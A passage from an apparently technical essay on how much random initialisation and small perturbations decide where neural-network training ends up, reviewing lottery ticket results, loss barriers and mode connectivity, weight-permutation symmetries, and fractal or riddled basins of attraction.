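The closest single number is 0.54, which is off by 0.17. But if the mask keeps the first, fourth and fifth paths, their signals add up, and the combined weight is $0.83 - 0.62 + 0.15 = 0.36$, which is off by 0.01.

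This works because five numbers have $2^5 = 32$ subsets, each with its own sum. Every extra number doubles the number of sums, which crowd into a range that grows much more slowly, so the typical gap between neighbouring sums roughly halves. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore needs only

$$n \ge C \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

random numbers, where $C$ is a constant. In their experiment, Pensia and colleagues used about 21 numbers per weight for an error of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the precision takes about ten more numbers. Matching single numbers would take about a hundred for the first level of precision and a thousand for the second.

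For a whole target network with $d$ neurons per layer and $l$ layers, the random network needs a width of $d \log(dl/\min\{\varepsilon,\delta\})$, up to a constant factor. Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic dependence on precision is unavoidable for two-layer networks. As a check, they rebuilt the 397,000 weights of a trained digit classifier as sums of random numbers, and its accuracy on MNIST stayed at 97.19%.

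Proving that a good subnetwork exists does not by itself provide a method for finding it. Finding the sums took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Choosing the best subset is a classic hard problem, and Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every dataset. The same is true of finding the best weights, though gradient descent often does well anyway.

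### Does training find a ready-made subnetwork?

Alignment writers have mostly been interested in the selection conjecture because it is about how ordinary models form. Daniel Kokotajlo's popular summary is a version of it. johnswentworth, whose post made the summary well known, called it a useful picture but doubted its strongest form, arguing that a random network is unlikely to contain a circuit that recognises dogs.

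Kokotajlo and others replied that masks like those of Zhou and colleagues seem to reveal such circuits. In response, johnswentworth said that "contains" is ambiguous. No neuron in the full random network responds reliably to dogs. The neurons in the subnetwork do so only after the mask cuts them off from the rest of the network, so the mask changes what they compute. Because they don't yet detect dogs without the mask, nothing would lead gradient descent on the full network to strengthen them as a dog detector.

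johnswentworth illustrated this with an imagined network that has several connections between every pair of neurons, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask can give any pair any whole-number weight, for instance 5 by keeping the 1 and the 4, and so can turn the network into any circuit of that size. Yet it seems wrong to say that the original network had anything useful in it. The subset-sum construction works the same way, with random weights instead of powers of two, so the same objection applies. The strong hypothesis is true, but it gives the selection conjecture very little support.

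Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that Frankle and Carbin had not shown that training the full network finds the ticket, or that the ticket's weights end up the same in the full network as when it trains alone. Abram Demski likewise distinguished between a ticket being present at the start and being easy for gradient descent to find.

The conjecture has some support. In the same discussion, a commenter called Vaniver argued that the simple picture was less wrong than this made it sound, because each weight belongs to many subnetworks, good and bad, and its gradient can be seen as a measure of how much it contributes to the good ones relative to the bad ones. Bebchuk and Shavit's near-codes fit this view, but a feature that is three-quarters right is far from a finished dog detector. The survey post *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* suggests testing the conjecture more directly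 by checking whether mask searches on untrained networks and pruning after training find nearly the same subnetwork.

johnswentworth proposed a different kind of ticket. If training moves the weights by only a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the trained network is close to a linear approximation:

$$f(x;\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

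The starting weights $\theta_0$ fix the set of functions that the right-hand side can produce, and these functions are the tickets. Training then selects one that fits the data. In a large network, many fit equally well, and on this account gradient descent effectively picks among them at random. A commenter replied that purely linear models do somewhat worse than real networks, even on fairly easy problems. Linear models also cannot explain how networks learn features, because in the linear picture the function each neuron computes never changes.

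### What is left to luck

The existence proofs count against the popular argument for unpredictability, which requires the random draw to determine something important before training begins. In Pensia and colleagues' theorem, the required width depends only logarithmically on the probability of failure $\delta$, so a modest increase in width makes an unlucky draw extremely rare. A large enough network therefore contains a good subnetwork under practically any seed.

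Under the theorem, a single random network of the required width also contains, with high probability, an approximation to every target network of the given size, including bad ones. If one target scores images by how much they look like dogs, another gives the opposite scores, because flipping the signs of the last layer's weights produces a target of the same size. The random network contains approximations to both, so it does not favour either. In the mask experiments, the training data determines which one is found, and changing the labels could produce the opposite classifier from the same random weights.

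Chance can still influence which of several good solutions a run reaches, as it did with Adnan and colleagues' tickets from different seeds. The proofs do not cover this because they do not describe training. The linear account does describe training and includes a random choice, but results over many seeds can still be forecast well when that choice is made from a fixed distribution. If nearly all the solutions that fit the data behave alike, which one a run reaches makes little difference.

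### Random changes to a pretrained model

Most developers who shape a chatbot's behaviour start from pretrained weights, so it also matters what small random changes do there. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all the weights of pretrained language models and counted how often the result was better at a task. If $s(\theta)$ is the model's score and $z$ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, they measured

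$$D(m) = P\big[\, s(\theta + \sigma z) \ge s(\theta) + m \,\big]$$

This is the share of random changes that improve the score by at least $m$. With the noise scale $\sigma$ set to 0.001, the share rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Improvements are so common around a large model that Gan and Isola call them a thicket. Most of the altered models improve on some tasks but not others, and one that gains on mathematics may lose on chemistry.

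The paper then uses this as a training method. The program tries up to 5,000 random changes, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of the resulting models' answers. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because the models trained by reinforcement learning usually answered only once, and they also improved when the final answer was a majority vote over several of their answers.

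Without pretraining, the method scored close to zero at every size. In a small experiment that suggests why, Gan and Isola randomly changed the weights of a network for continuing curves, both before and after training it. Before any training, small changes hardly affected the shape of its predictions. After training on many kinds of curve, each change gave a different plausible continuation. After training only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect on lines, and the changes made little difference. So the predictions varied more around the trained weights when the training data was more varied.

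Some of the improvement is only better formatting. With this method, a model with 3 billion weights scored 86.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then got most of them without changing the weights. To make each variant, they added a fixed random number to the score the model gives each token before choosing the next one, so that one variant might slightly favour "so" and another "thus". They then selected and combined the variants as before. They also tried ordinary sampling, in which the unaltered model answers 50 times with some randomness and the majority answer is used. The table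 shows accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights.

| Task | Unaltered model, one answer | Random weight changes | Random token preferences | Ordinary sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

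The weight changes got 5,000 tries, against 1,000 for the token preferences. When both methods got 5,000, they were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, with selection mattering more for weak models. They do not rule out real specialists near the pretrained weights. They also tested no model above 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured the density of improvements in models of up to 32 billion.

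On these tasks, slightly changing a model's weights has about as much effect as changing the choice of words or asking the same model again. The thickets therefore give less support to the argument from randomness, since they don't show that a slight change to the weights turns a model into a different one.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation, which resembles the selection conjecture but applies after pretraining. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding one list of numbers to each layer's internal state, the same for every input. This raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard fine-tuning method that can treat each input differently. They infer that the pretrained model already has the ability and only needs its internal state shifted to use it. If so, a random weight change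 helps when it happens to cause roughly the right shift.

These abilities develop during training. In checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the same kind of push already worked for classifying text after 9 billion tokens, but it did not help with science questions until after 105 billion. The abilities that post-training draws on therefore come largely from pretraining, and developers choose the pretraining data.

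Gröger and colleagues also measured how far the push could stray in size and direction before it stopped working, and then tried 300 random weight changes per model. Some of these changes helped on new GSM8K questions in 12 of the 18 models. The search also covered nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language or persona, but found helpful changes for at least one of them in only 8 models. Random changes produced a behaviour more often when the push for it could stray further and still work. They did not work in any model for the three behaviours that needed the most exact push.

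## When in training the outcome is settled

In the popular summary of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the random starting weights decide the result and training only reveals it. If that were right, two runs that start with the same weights should reach the same solution even when they see the data in a different order. Researchers have tested this, and have repeated the test on partly trained networks to find out how long chance continues to affect the final solution.

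### Loss barriers

The test needs a way to tell whether two trained networks, with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, have reached the same solution. The usual method is to look at the networks in between. If $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1, the mixture $\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$ is another full list of weights, so it defines a network with a loss $L$ of its own. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_A$. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss at its two ends:

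$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.3. Two networks with no barrier between them beyond measurement noise have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a low-loss solution). Researchers usually take this to mean that they lie in the same low-loss region.

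A barrier between two networks shows only that the loss rises along the straight line connecting them, and earlier work had found curved paths of constant loss between image networks trained from different seeds. The absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, because two networks can disagree on individual examples even when every network on the line between them has a low average loss.

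### Splitting a run in two

Frankle and colleagues introduced the test in the same 2019 paper that tied the success of pruned networks to training noise. They train a network for $k$ steps, make two copies, and train both copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then test 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two trained networks, measuring the share of images each mixture gets wrong instead of its loss. They call the network at step $k$ stable if the barrier is below 2 percentage points. Each figure averages nine comparisons, three for each of three initialisations.

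With $k = 0$, the copies share only their starting weights. Only LeNet, the small digit classifier, was stable from there, with error rising by less than one percentage point. For every larger network, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. But they all became stable later in training, most of them soon after the start. The pruned subnetworks in the table come from iterative magnitude pruning, with the surviving weights reset to their values at step $k$ before the split.

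| Network and data | Full network stable from | Weights kept after pruning | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | 3.5% | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 (3%) | 16.8% | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 (1.6%) | 1.5% | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 of 90 (20%) | 30% | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
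| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 of 171 (16%) | 30% | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

A late split leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for a full-length run after the split, restarting the learning rate schedule. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from those without the extra training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the main result with ResNet-20. It also tested a much deeper network, ResNet-110, on CIFAR-100, and the loss along the line again fell as the split came later.

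The ImageNet figures depend somewhat on whether stability is measured on the training images or the test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

In every network except the smallest, LeNet, the early part of training determines which region a run reaches. The starting weights do not settle this, because two runs from the same weights end in different regions, so the popular summary gets the timing wrong for these networks. LeNet is also the network on which the original lottery ticket experiments worked best.

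In the second half of the paper, heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. With standard settings and weights reset to their initial values, the ResNet-20 subnetwork was unstable and 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. With a lower learning rate or with warm-up, it was stable and matched the full network. Rewinding the weights to a slightly later step made the unstable subnetworks stable, and their accuracy recovered at nearly the same step. Except in LeNet, subnetworks with a random mask or fresh starting weights were unstable and less accurate, no matter which training step Frankle and colleagues started them from.

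Nobody has fully explained the link between stability and accuracy. A full network reaches its normal accuracy even from an unstable start, and with light pruning, even a random mask can match the full network. But at extreme levels of pruning, the subnetworks that match it, called winning tickets, are the ones that reach the same region regardless of the noise in later training.

### Changing a single weight

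Frankle and colleagues' copies receive different noise at every step after the split, so their experiment can't show how small a disturbance is enough. Kwok and colleagues removed all the noise except one controlled change. They train a network to step $t$, copy it, and change the copy's weights once:

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random change about as large as the network's starting weights, and $\sigma$ scales it down, so $\sigma = 0.01$ means a change about 1% of that size. Both networks then train to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. When $\sigma$ is zero, the two finished networks are identical, so any difference between them when $\sigma$ is above zero must come from that change.

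They drew $\varepsilon$ in two ways. One imitates an extra training step on a random mini-batch, so it points in a direction that training might well have taken. The other adds Gaussian noise to all the weights, with no preferred direction.

In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then applied this change to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight still produced a barrier. The disturbance was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so without deterministic arithmetic, two runs with the same seed can end in different regions.

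The sensitivity fades quickly. The same small changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. This is step 125 of 25,000, about a third of one pass through the data, and falls within the warm-up period. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier.

This does not conflict with the 3% that Frankle and colleagues reported for ResNet-20, because their copies keep receiving different noise after the split, while the copies here receive one disturbance and then train identically. Kwok and colleagues ran both versions and confirmed that the barrier from a single disturbance is a lower bound on the barrier from continuing noise.

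At the start of training, both Gaussian noise and a change that imitated a training step led to large barriers, which suggests that untrained networks are sensitive to changes in general, not just to changes in particular directions. Later, the direction mattered more, and networks tolerated Gaussian noise better than the imitated training step.

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where the simplest models predict that a small error grows exponentially:

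$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta'_t\rVert \approx \lVert\sigma\varepsilon\rVert \, e^{\lambda t}$$

with $\lambda$ setting the rate of growth. Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew this way over training. Kwok and colleagues don't know what sets the actual rate. They also mention an unexplained exception from earlier work, in which a network that started very close to a random "teacher" network, and trained to imitate it, moved far away but stayed in the same region.

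Some training settings reduce the sensitivity. Making the warm-up ten times as long helped, and so did using a wider network with fewer layers and about the same number of weights. The wider network was the most stable of the single variations, and combining it with the longer warm-up improved stability further. Even with both, a single small change at the start of training produced a barrier. The Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable than plain gradient descent did. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on larger batches and weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step), so it is best to draw no conclusion about either.

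Test accuracy was 88 to 90% under all these settings, so developers can make training less sensitive to chance without an obvious drop in accuracy, at least in small image networks. For training from scratch, though, step 1 of the argument from randomness is well supported if "solution" means a region of low loss, because a tiny difference changes which region a run reaches.

### Starting from a pretrained model

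Image networks were much less sensitive to small changes when training started from pretrained weights, as the evidence so far would suggest. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), changes of up to 1% of the initial scale led to barriers of 0.01 or less. Fine-tuning from very early checkpoints was more like training from scratch.

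The weights still moved apart in these experiments. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from a late checkpoint, the distance between the two networks was about 39 when the initial change was 0.001% and about 40 when it was a thousand times larger, with no barrier in either case. So even a tiny disturbance can lead to clearly different weights without moving the run to another region.

In language models, however, longer pretraining did not consistently make the result more stable. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a re-creation of Google's BERT, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned each on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one statement follows from another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers.

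They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They started from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later checkpoints again led to higher barriers. A vision transformer given an additional round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a long-trained model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle when the task changes.

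The fine-tuning results bear more closely on chatbots than the ResNet-20 results do, because two post-training runs normally share their starting weights. Long pretraining does not guarantee that every later run reaches the same region. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which training noise alone sent fine-tuned language models to separate regions. But the evidence is thin. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, the largest language model is small by current standards, and a barrier on a mathematics task is not evidence about what a model refuses or pursues. In the BERT models, the distance between two sets of weights also barely correlated with the barrier between them, although the correlation was strong in ResNet-20.

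### The same network in a different order

Two runs can learn the same features in different neurons, so a barrier could appear even between networks that behave identically. A barrier alone therefore doesn't show that the runs found different solutions.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show this. Let its output be

$$f(x) = \max(0, a_1 x) + \max(0, a_2 x)$$

With $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$, the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, and the output is $|x|$. With $a_1 = -1$ and $a_2 = 1$, the neurons swap roles and the output is again $|x|$. Halfway between the two, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. If the task is to compute $|x|$, the loss is zero at both ends of the line and large in the middle. Swapping the two neurons in one network removes this barrier.

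Real networks offer far more ways to do this. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{55109}$ orderings of ResNet-50's neurons that all compute the same function. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that barriers between ordinary trained networks come only from differences in ordering, so the neurons of most networks that gradient descent produces could be reordered to leave no barrier between any two of them. If so, chance would select only an ordering, which has no effect on behaviour, and runs would reach essentially the same region.

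Testing the conjecture requires finding the right ordering of the neurons, and there are too many orderings to try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues used three methods. The first pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. The second pairs neurons with similar weights. It is much faster but harder to do exactly, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of the next, so the program improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. The third starts from the result of the second and adjusts it by training to reduce the loss of the halfway mixture.

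These methods brought the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 down to zero for the first time. The two networks had different initialisations and data orders. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. *BUMP* (2026) adds that the method worked only with one type of normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside a network) and in networks 16 to 32 times as wide as usual. Later work extended it to other types of normalisation.

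Mathematical support for the conjecture is limited. Entezari and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks before training, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023). Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect. Gradient descent apparently doesn't produce such pairs in the cases they tried, so the near-equivalence they observed depends on the training method as well as the network's shape.

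The evidence also supports less than the conjecture seems to imply, because the experiments align networks only in pairs, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out. For all networks to share one region, each would need a single ordering of its neurons that removes its barriers with all the others at once. The paper gives only preliminary evidence that this may be possible, having found that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider.

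### Does reordering explain the butterfly effect?

Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching, the second of these methods, to their pairs of ResNet-20 networks, and it did not lower the barriers at all. Weight matching usually lowers barriers at least somewhat, even between networks with different initialisations, and these pairs began with the same weights. The researchers therefore conclude that the runs learned different functions and did not merely store the same features in a different order.

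They acknowledge that the matching is approximate, so a better ordering might exist that the program did not find. This caveat is serious because their ResNet-20 was far narrower than the networks in which Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero. In the fine-tuned transformers, the program found no reordering to try.

A second measurement does not depend on matching neurons one by one. Kwok and colleagues compared the patterns of response in the last block of each network over the same set of images, using a score that ignores the order of the neurons. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar responses. And when they averaged the outputs of the two ResNets in a pair, the accuracy of the average rose with the dissimilarity of their responses. Two copies of one function would gain nothing from averaging. (Fine-tuned vision transformers did not show this last pattern.)

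For transformers, a 2026 result makes the failure of weight matching much less informative. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, start from the fact that a transformer can be rewritten in many more ways than by reordering. Its attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, use two tables of weights called queries, $W_Q$, and keys, $W_K$. Only their product affects the output. For any invertible matrix $M$,

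$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

so a run can end with any of infinitely many pairs of tables that do the same job. One can also rotate the whole internal signal that passes from layer to layer, as long as every layer undoes the rotation when it reads the signal.

Li and Shen searched for rewritings of this kind that lower the loss along the line between independently trained models without changing what each model computes. The table gives the loss barriers for two Pythia language models, tested on Wikipedia text, and for a large vision transformer, tested on ImageNet.

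| Method | Pythia, 160 million weights | Pythia, 1 billion weights | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.28 | 4.60 | 6.47 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 | 4.75 | 6.48 |
| Learned rewriting of one model (earlier method) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Learned rewriting of both models | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

A barrier of 6.28 means that the worst mixture typically gives the correct next token a probability more than 500 times lower than the original models do. With a barrier of 0.18, the probability is only about a sixth lower. Weight matching barely helped, even though Li and Shen's version accounts for the additional symmetries. The improvement came from using the loss itself to guide the search.

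Almost all of the barrier between these models therefore came from how they stored what they had learned. This doesn't hold equally for every model, since the barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, the initialisation or the details of the optimiser may explain the difference.

The reordering objection therefore correctly shows that a barrier between two language models before alignment is not good evidence that they learned different things. A low barrier after alignment doesn't show that they learned the same thing either, because the barrier measures only average loss. Reordering neurons never changes a network's answers, so it can't explain why Adnan and colleagues' networks from different seeds disagreed on 9.3% of test images.

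### How long the initialisation leaves a trace

A run that has become insensitive to new noise may still carry traces of its starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured one such trace in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They multiplied the usual random starting weights by a scale factor between 0.1 and 2.5, trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds for each scale, and checked whether average test accuracy still depended on the scale at the end of training.

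With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and 128 images per batch, test accuracy depended heavily on the size of the starting weights. It was 85.0% with the smallest weights and 58.6% with the largest, although both sets of networks fitted more than 99.5% of their training images. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the gap, so the effect of the starting weights can persist through very long training, even in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

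Other training methods largely removed the effect. With the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, Adam and two related optimisers left a spread of only 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points across the scales. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate ten times higher and a strong penalty on large weights cut the spread to 0.3 points. Under a standard well-tuned recipe, which reached 94.2% accuracy, the spread was zero.

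Das and colleagues propose that the time it takes to lose the trace depends on accumulated regularisation, meaning whatever pushes the weights towards some solutions regardless of how well they fit the data. Two of the quantities they use are

$$T_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda \sum_k \eta_k$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The second is easy to follow. Each step multiplies a weight by $1 - \lambda\eta_k$ before the gradient is added, so after many steps about $e^{-T_{\text{decay}}}$ of the starting value remains. With $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a constant learning rate of 0.1, a step keeps 99.995% of it, and 50,000 steps keep about 8%.

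The first quantity, which concerns the noise from small random batches, quadruples when the learning rate doubles. Doubling the batch size cuts it to a quarter over the same number of epochs, because there are half as many steps and each contributes half as much. This fits the finding that large batches and low learning rates preserve the trace longest.

These experiments vary the size of the starting weights, not the random numbers the seed produces. Even if a recipe removes the effect of scale on average accuracy, the particular draw could still determine which region a run reaches. Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 also used a learning rate of 0.1, and changing one weight was still enough to redirect it. Das and colleagues do show that the influence of the initialisation depends on choices the developer controls.

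### Features that stand out early

A barrier describes a whole network, but parts of what a network learns may settle at different times. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) followed individual features in a sparse autoencoder applied to one layer of Pythia-160M. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into separate features, hoping that each responds to one recognisable kind of input.

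Yang took the 100 tokens to which each feature responds most strongly and measured the feature's purity, the share of those tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them. A feature that responds only to verbs scores 1, and 100 random tokens score about 0.22.

Yang then ranked the features by purity after 1,000 of 20,000 training steps. By the end of training, the top tenth from this early ranking had an average purity of 0.82, and the bottom tenth 0.47. The early and final rankings were modestly correlated (0.41 across three seeds). The correlation was about as strong among features that respond to rare words as among those that respond to common ones, so very frequent words like "the" do not explain it.

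The starting point predicted almost nothing about the features' final ranking. The correlation with that ranking was 0.03 at step 46 and only 0.06 at step 178. It then rose to 0.16 at step 261, 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 halfway through training. The final ranking thus started to become predictable during a short early period, but the order of the features still changed a good deal after that.

Yang explains the early rise with a standard model of how a balanced state breaks down:

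$$\frac{du}{dt} = \mu u - c u^3 + \text{noise}$$

Here $u$ is how far a feature has moved from a state in which all features are alike, and $c$ is a positive constant. While $\mu$ is negative, any small displacement shrinks back towards zero. Once training makes $\mu$ positive, the balanced state becomes unstable and $u$ grows towards $+\sqrt{\mu/c}$ or $-\sqrt{\mu/c}$. Tiny random differences determine which, and once $u$ has moved far enough, noise of the same size can no longer easily bring it back. This would also explain why changing a single weight can redirect a network at the start of training but not a few hundred steps later, although Yang did not test that.

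Yang calls the connection to lottery tickets a weak analogy. The winning features can be identified only after training has begun, and they have to keep training alongside all the other features, whereas a winning ticket can train alone. The language model also stayed fixed, so the experiment shows when the autoencoder's features form, not when the language model's own features do.

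## Whether tiny errors rule out prediction in principle

If changing one starting weight can send a training run to a different region, then predicting where the run ends requires knowing its starting weights very precisely. Usually this is only a practical difficulty, because better measurement gives better predictions. But in some systems even enormous gains in precision hardly improve predictions, and neural-network training may be one of those systems.

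### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight several years before Kwok and colleagues did. They trained ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 with every source of chance held fixed, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can record, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch and by more than ten after three (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end of training, the accuracies were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

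Networks with similar scores can still give different answers, so Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks this way, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight, and compared them in pairs. They did the same with networks in which all the usual random choices varied. The table shows the average churn, as a percentage, for several networks, including a small one that predicts the next word in a text.

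| Network and data | All random choices vary | One bit changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank (text) | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Except on MNIST, changing one bit in the initial weights makes trained networks disagree as much as changing the random seed does. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to the instability of training, which amplifies any change to the weights, whether it comes from a new data order or a rounding error. Every source of noise therefore has about the same effect.

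The amplification needs at least one hidden layer. In a linear model, which has none, a one-bit change never altered a test prediction, and training stayed close to that of the unchanged model throughout. The loss of a linear model has a single valley, and training leads into it from every starting point. Adding one hidden layer made the final loss vary about 10,000 times as much.

One bit is the smallest change the computer can represent, so this experiment alone can't show whether more precision would help predict the outcome. That depends on how the chance of a different outcome falls as the difference between two starting points shrinks, which varies greatly between kinds of system.

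### Chaos with a single destination

If an error of size $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$, as in the simplest models of chaos, it reaches a size $\Delta$ that matters after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

If errors double at every step, an error of one in a million grows to full size in about 20 steps, and an error of one in a trillion does so in about 40. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about 20 steps.

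Tiny errors limit predictions of the exact path. But if the system has only one attractor, which is the set of states in which paths eventually settle, we can still predict that it will end up there. If a training run wandered chaotically among networks with the same behaviour, we could forecast that behaviour without knowing the precise starting point, even though we couldn't predict the weights.

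### Fractal boundaries

Prediction becomes harder when there are several attractors. Each has its own basin of attraction, all the starting points that lead to it, and an error matters if it carries the start across the boundary into another basin. Let $f(\varepsilon)$ be the probability that two starts about $\varepsilon$ apart end at different attractors. In many systems it follows a power law,

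$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\varphi}$$

where $\varphi$ is called the uncertainty exponent. If two basins meet along a smooth line, only starts in a strip along that line are in doubt. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the width of the strip, so $\varphi = 1$ and precision pays off in full.

A fractal boundary has finer folds at every magnification, so far more starting points lie close to it than to a smooth one. In a plane, a boundary's dimension $d$ measures how much of the space it fills, from 1 for a smooth line to nearly 2 for a line so crumpled that it almost covers the plane. Covering the boundary takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ squares of side $\varepsilon$, each with an area of $\varepsilon^2$, so the area in doubt is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-d}$, which gives $\varphi = 2 - d$.

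Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found such boundaries in the training of very small networks, each with 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights. He trained them over a fine grid of settings, such as one learning rate for each layer, and marked where the loss converged and where training diverged. The border between the two regions stayed intricate over more than ten powers of ten in magnification, even when the network was linear or the dataset contained only one example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the test to the type of transformer used in chatbots, reports that the fractal dimensions Sohl-Dickstein measured ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, depending on the setup.

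A boundary like this can arise in very simple settings. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple loss functions. The boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough that the loss curved downward in places.

These boundaries separate settings where training works from settings where it fails, so they do not show that chance determines which of two good solutions training reaches. A developer can also stay far from them by choosing a lower learning rate. These fractal boundaries also have zero area. Almost every point has a neighbourhood, however small, in which all points share its outcome, so with enough precision the outcome there is certain.

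### Riddled basins

In a riddled basin, no point has such a safe neighbourhood. If $\beta$ is the basin of one attractor and $B_\delta(\theta)$ is the ball of radius $\delta$ around a start $\theta$, the basin is riddled when

$$\mathrm{vol}\big(B_\delta(\theta) \setminus \beta\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \beta \text{ and every } \delta > 0$$

So every ball around every start in the basin, however small, contains a non-zero volume of starts that lead to a different outcome. Mathematicians call such a basin a fat fractal because it has volume, whereas an ordinary fractal boundary has none.

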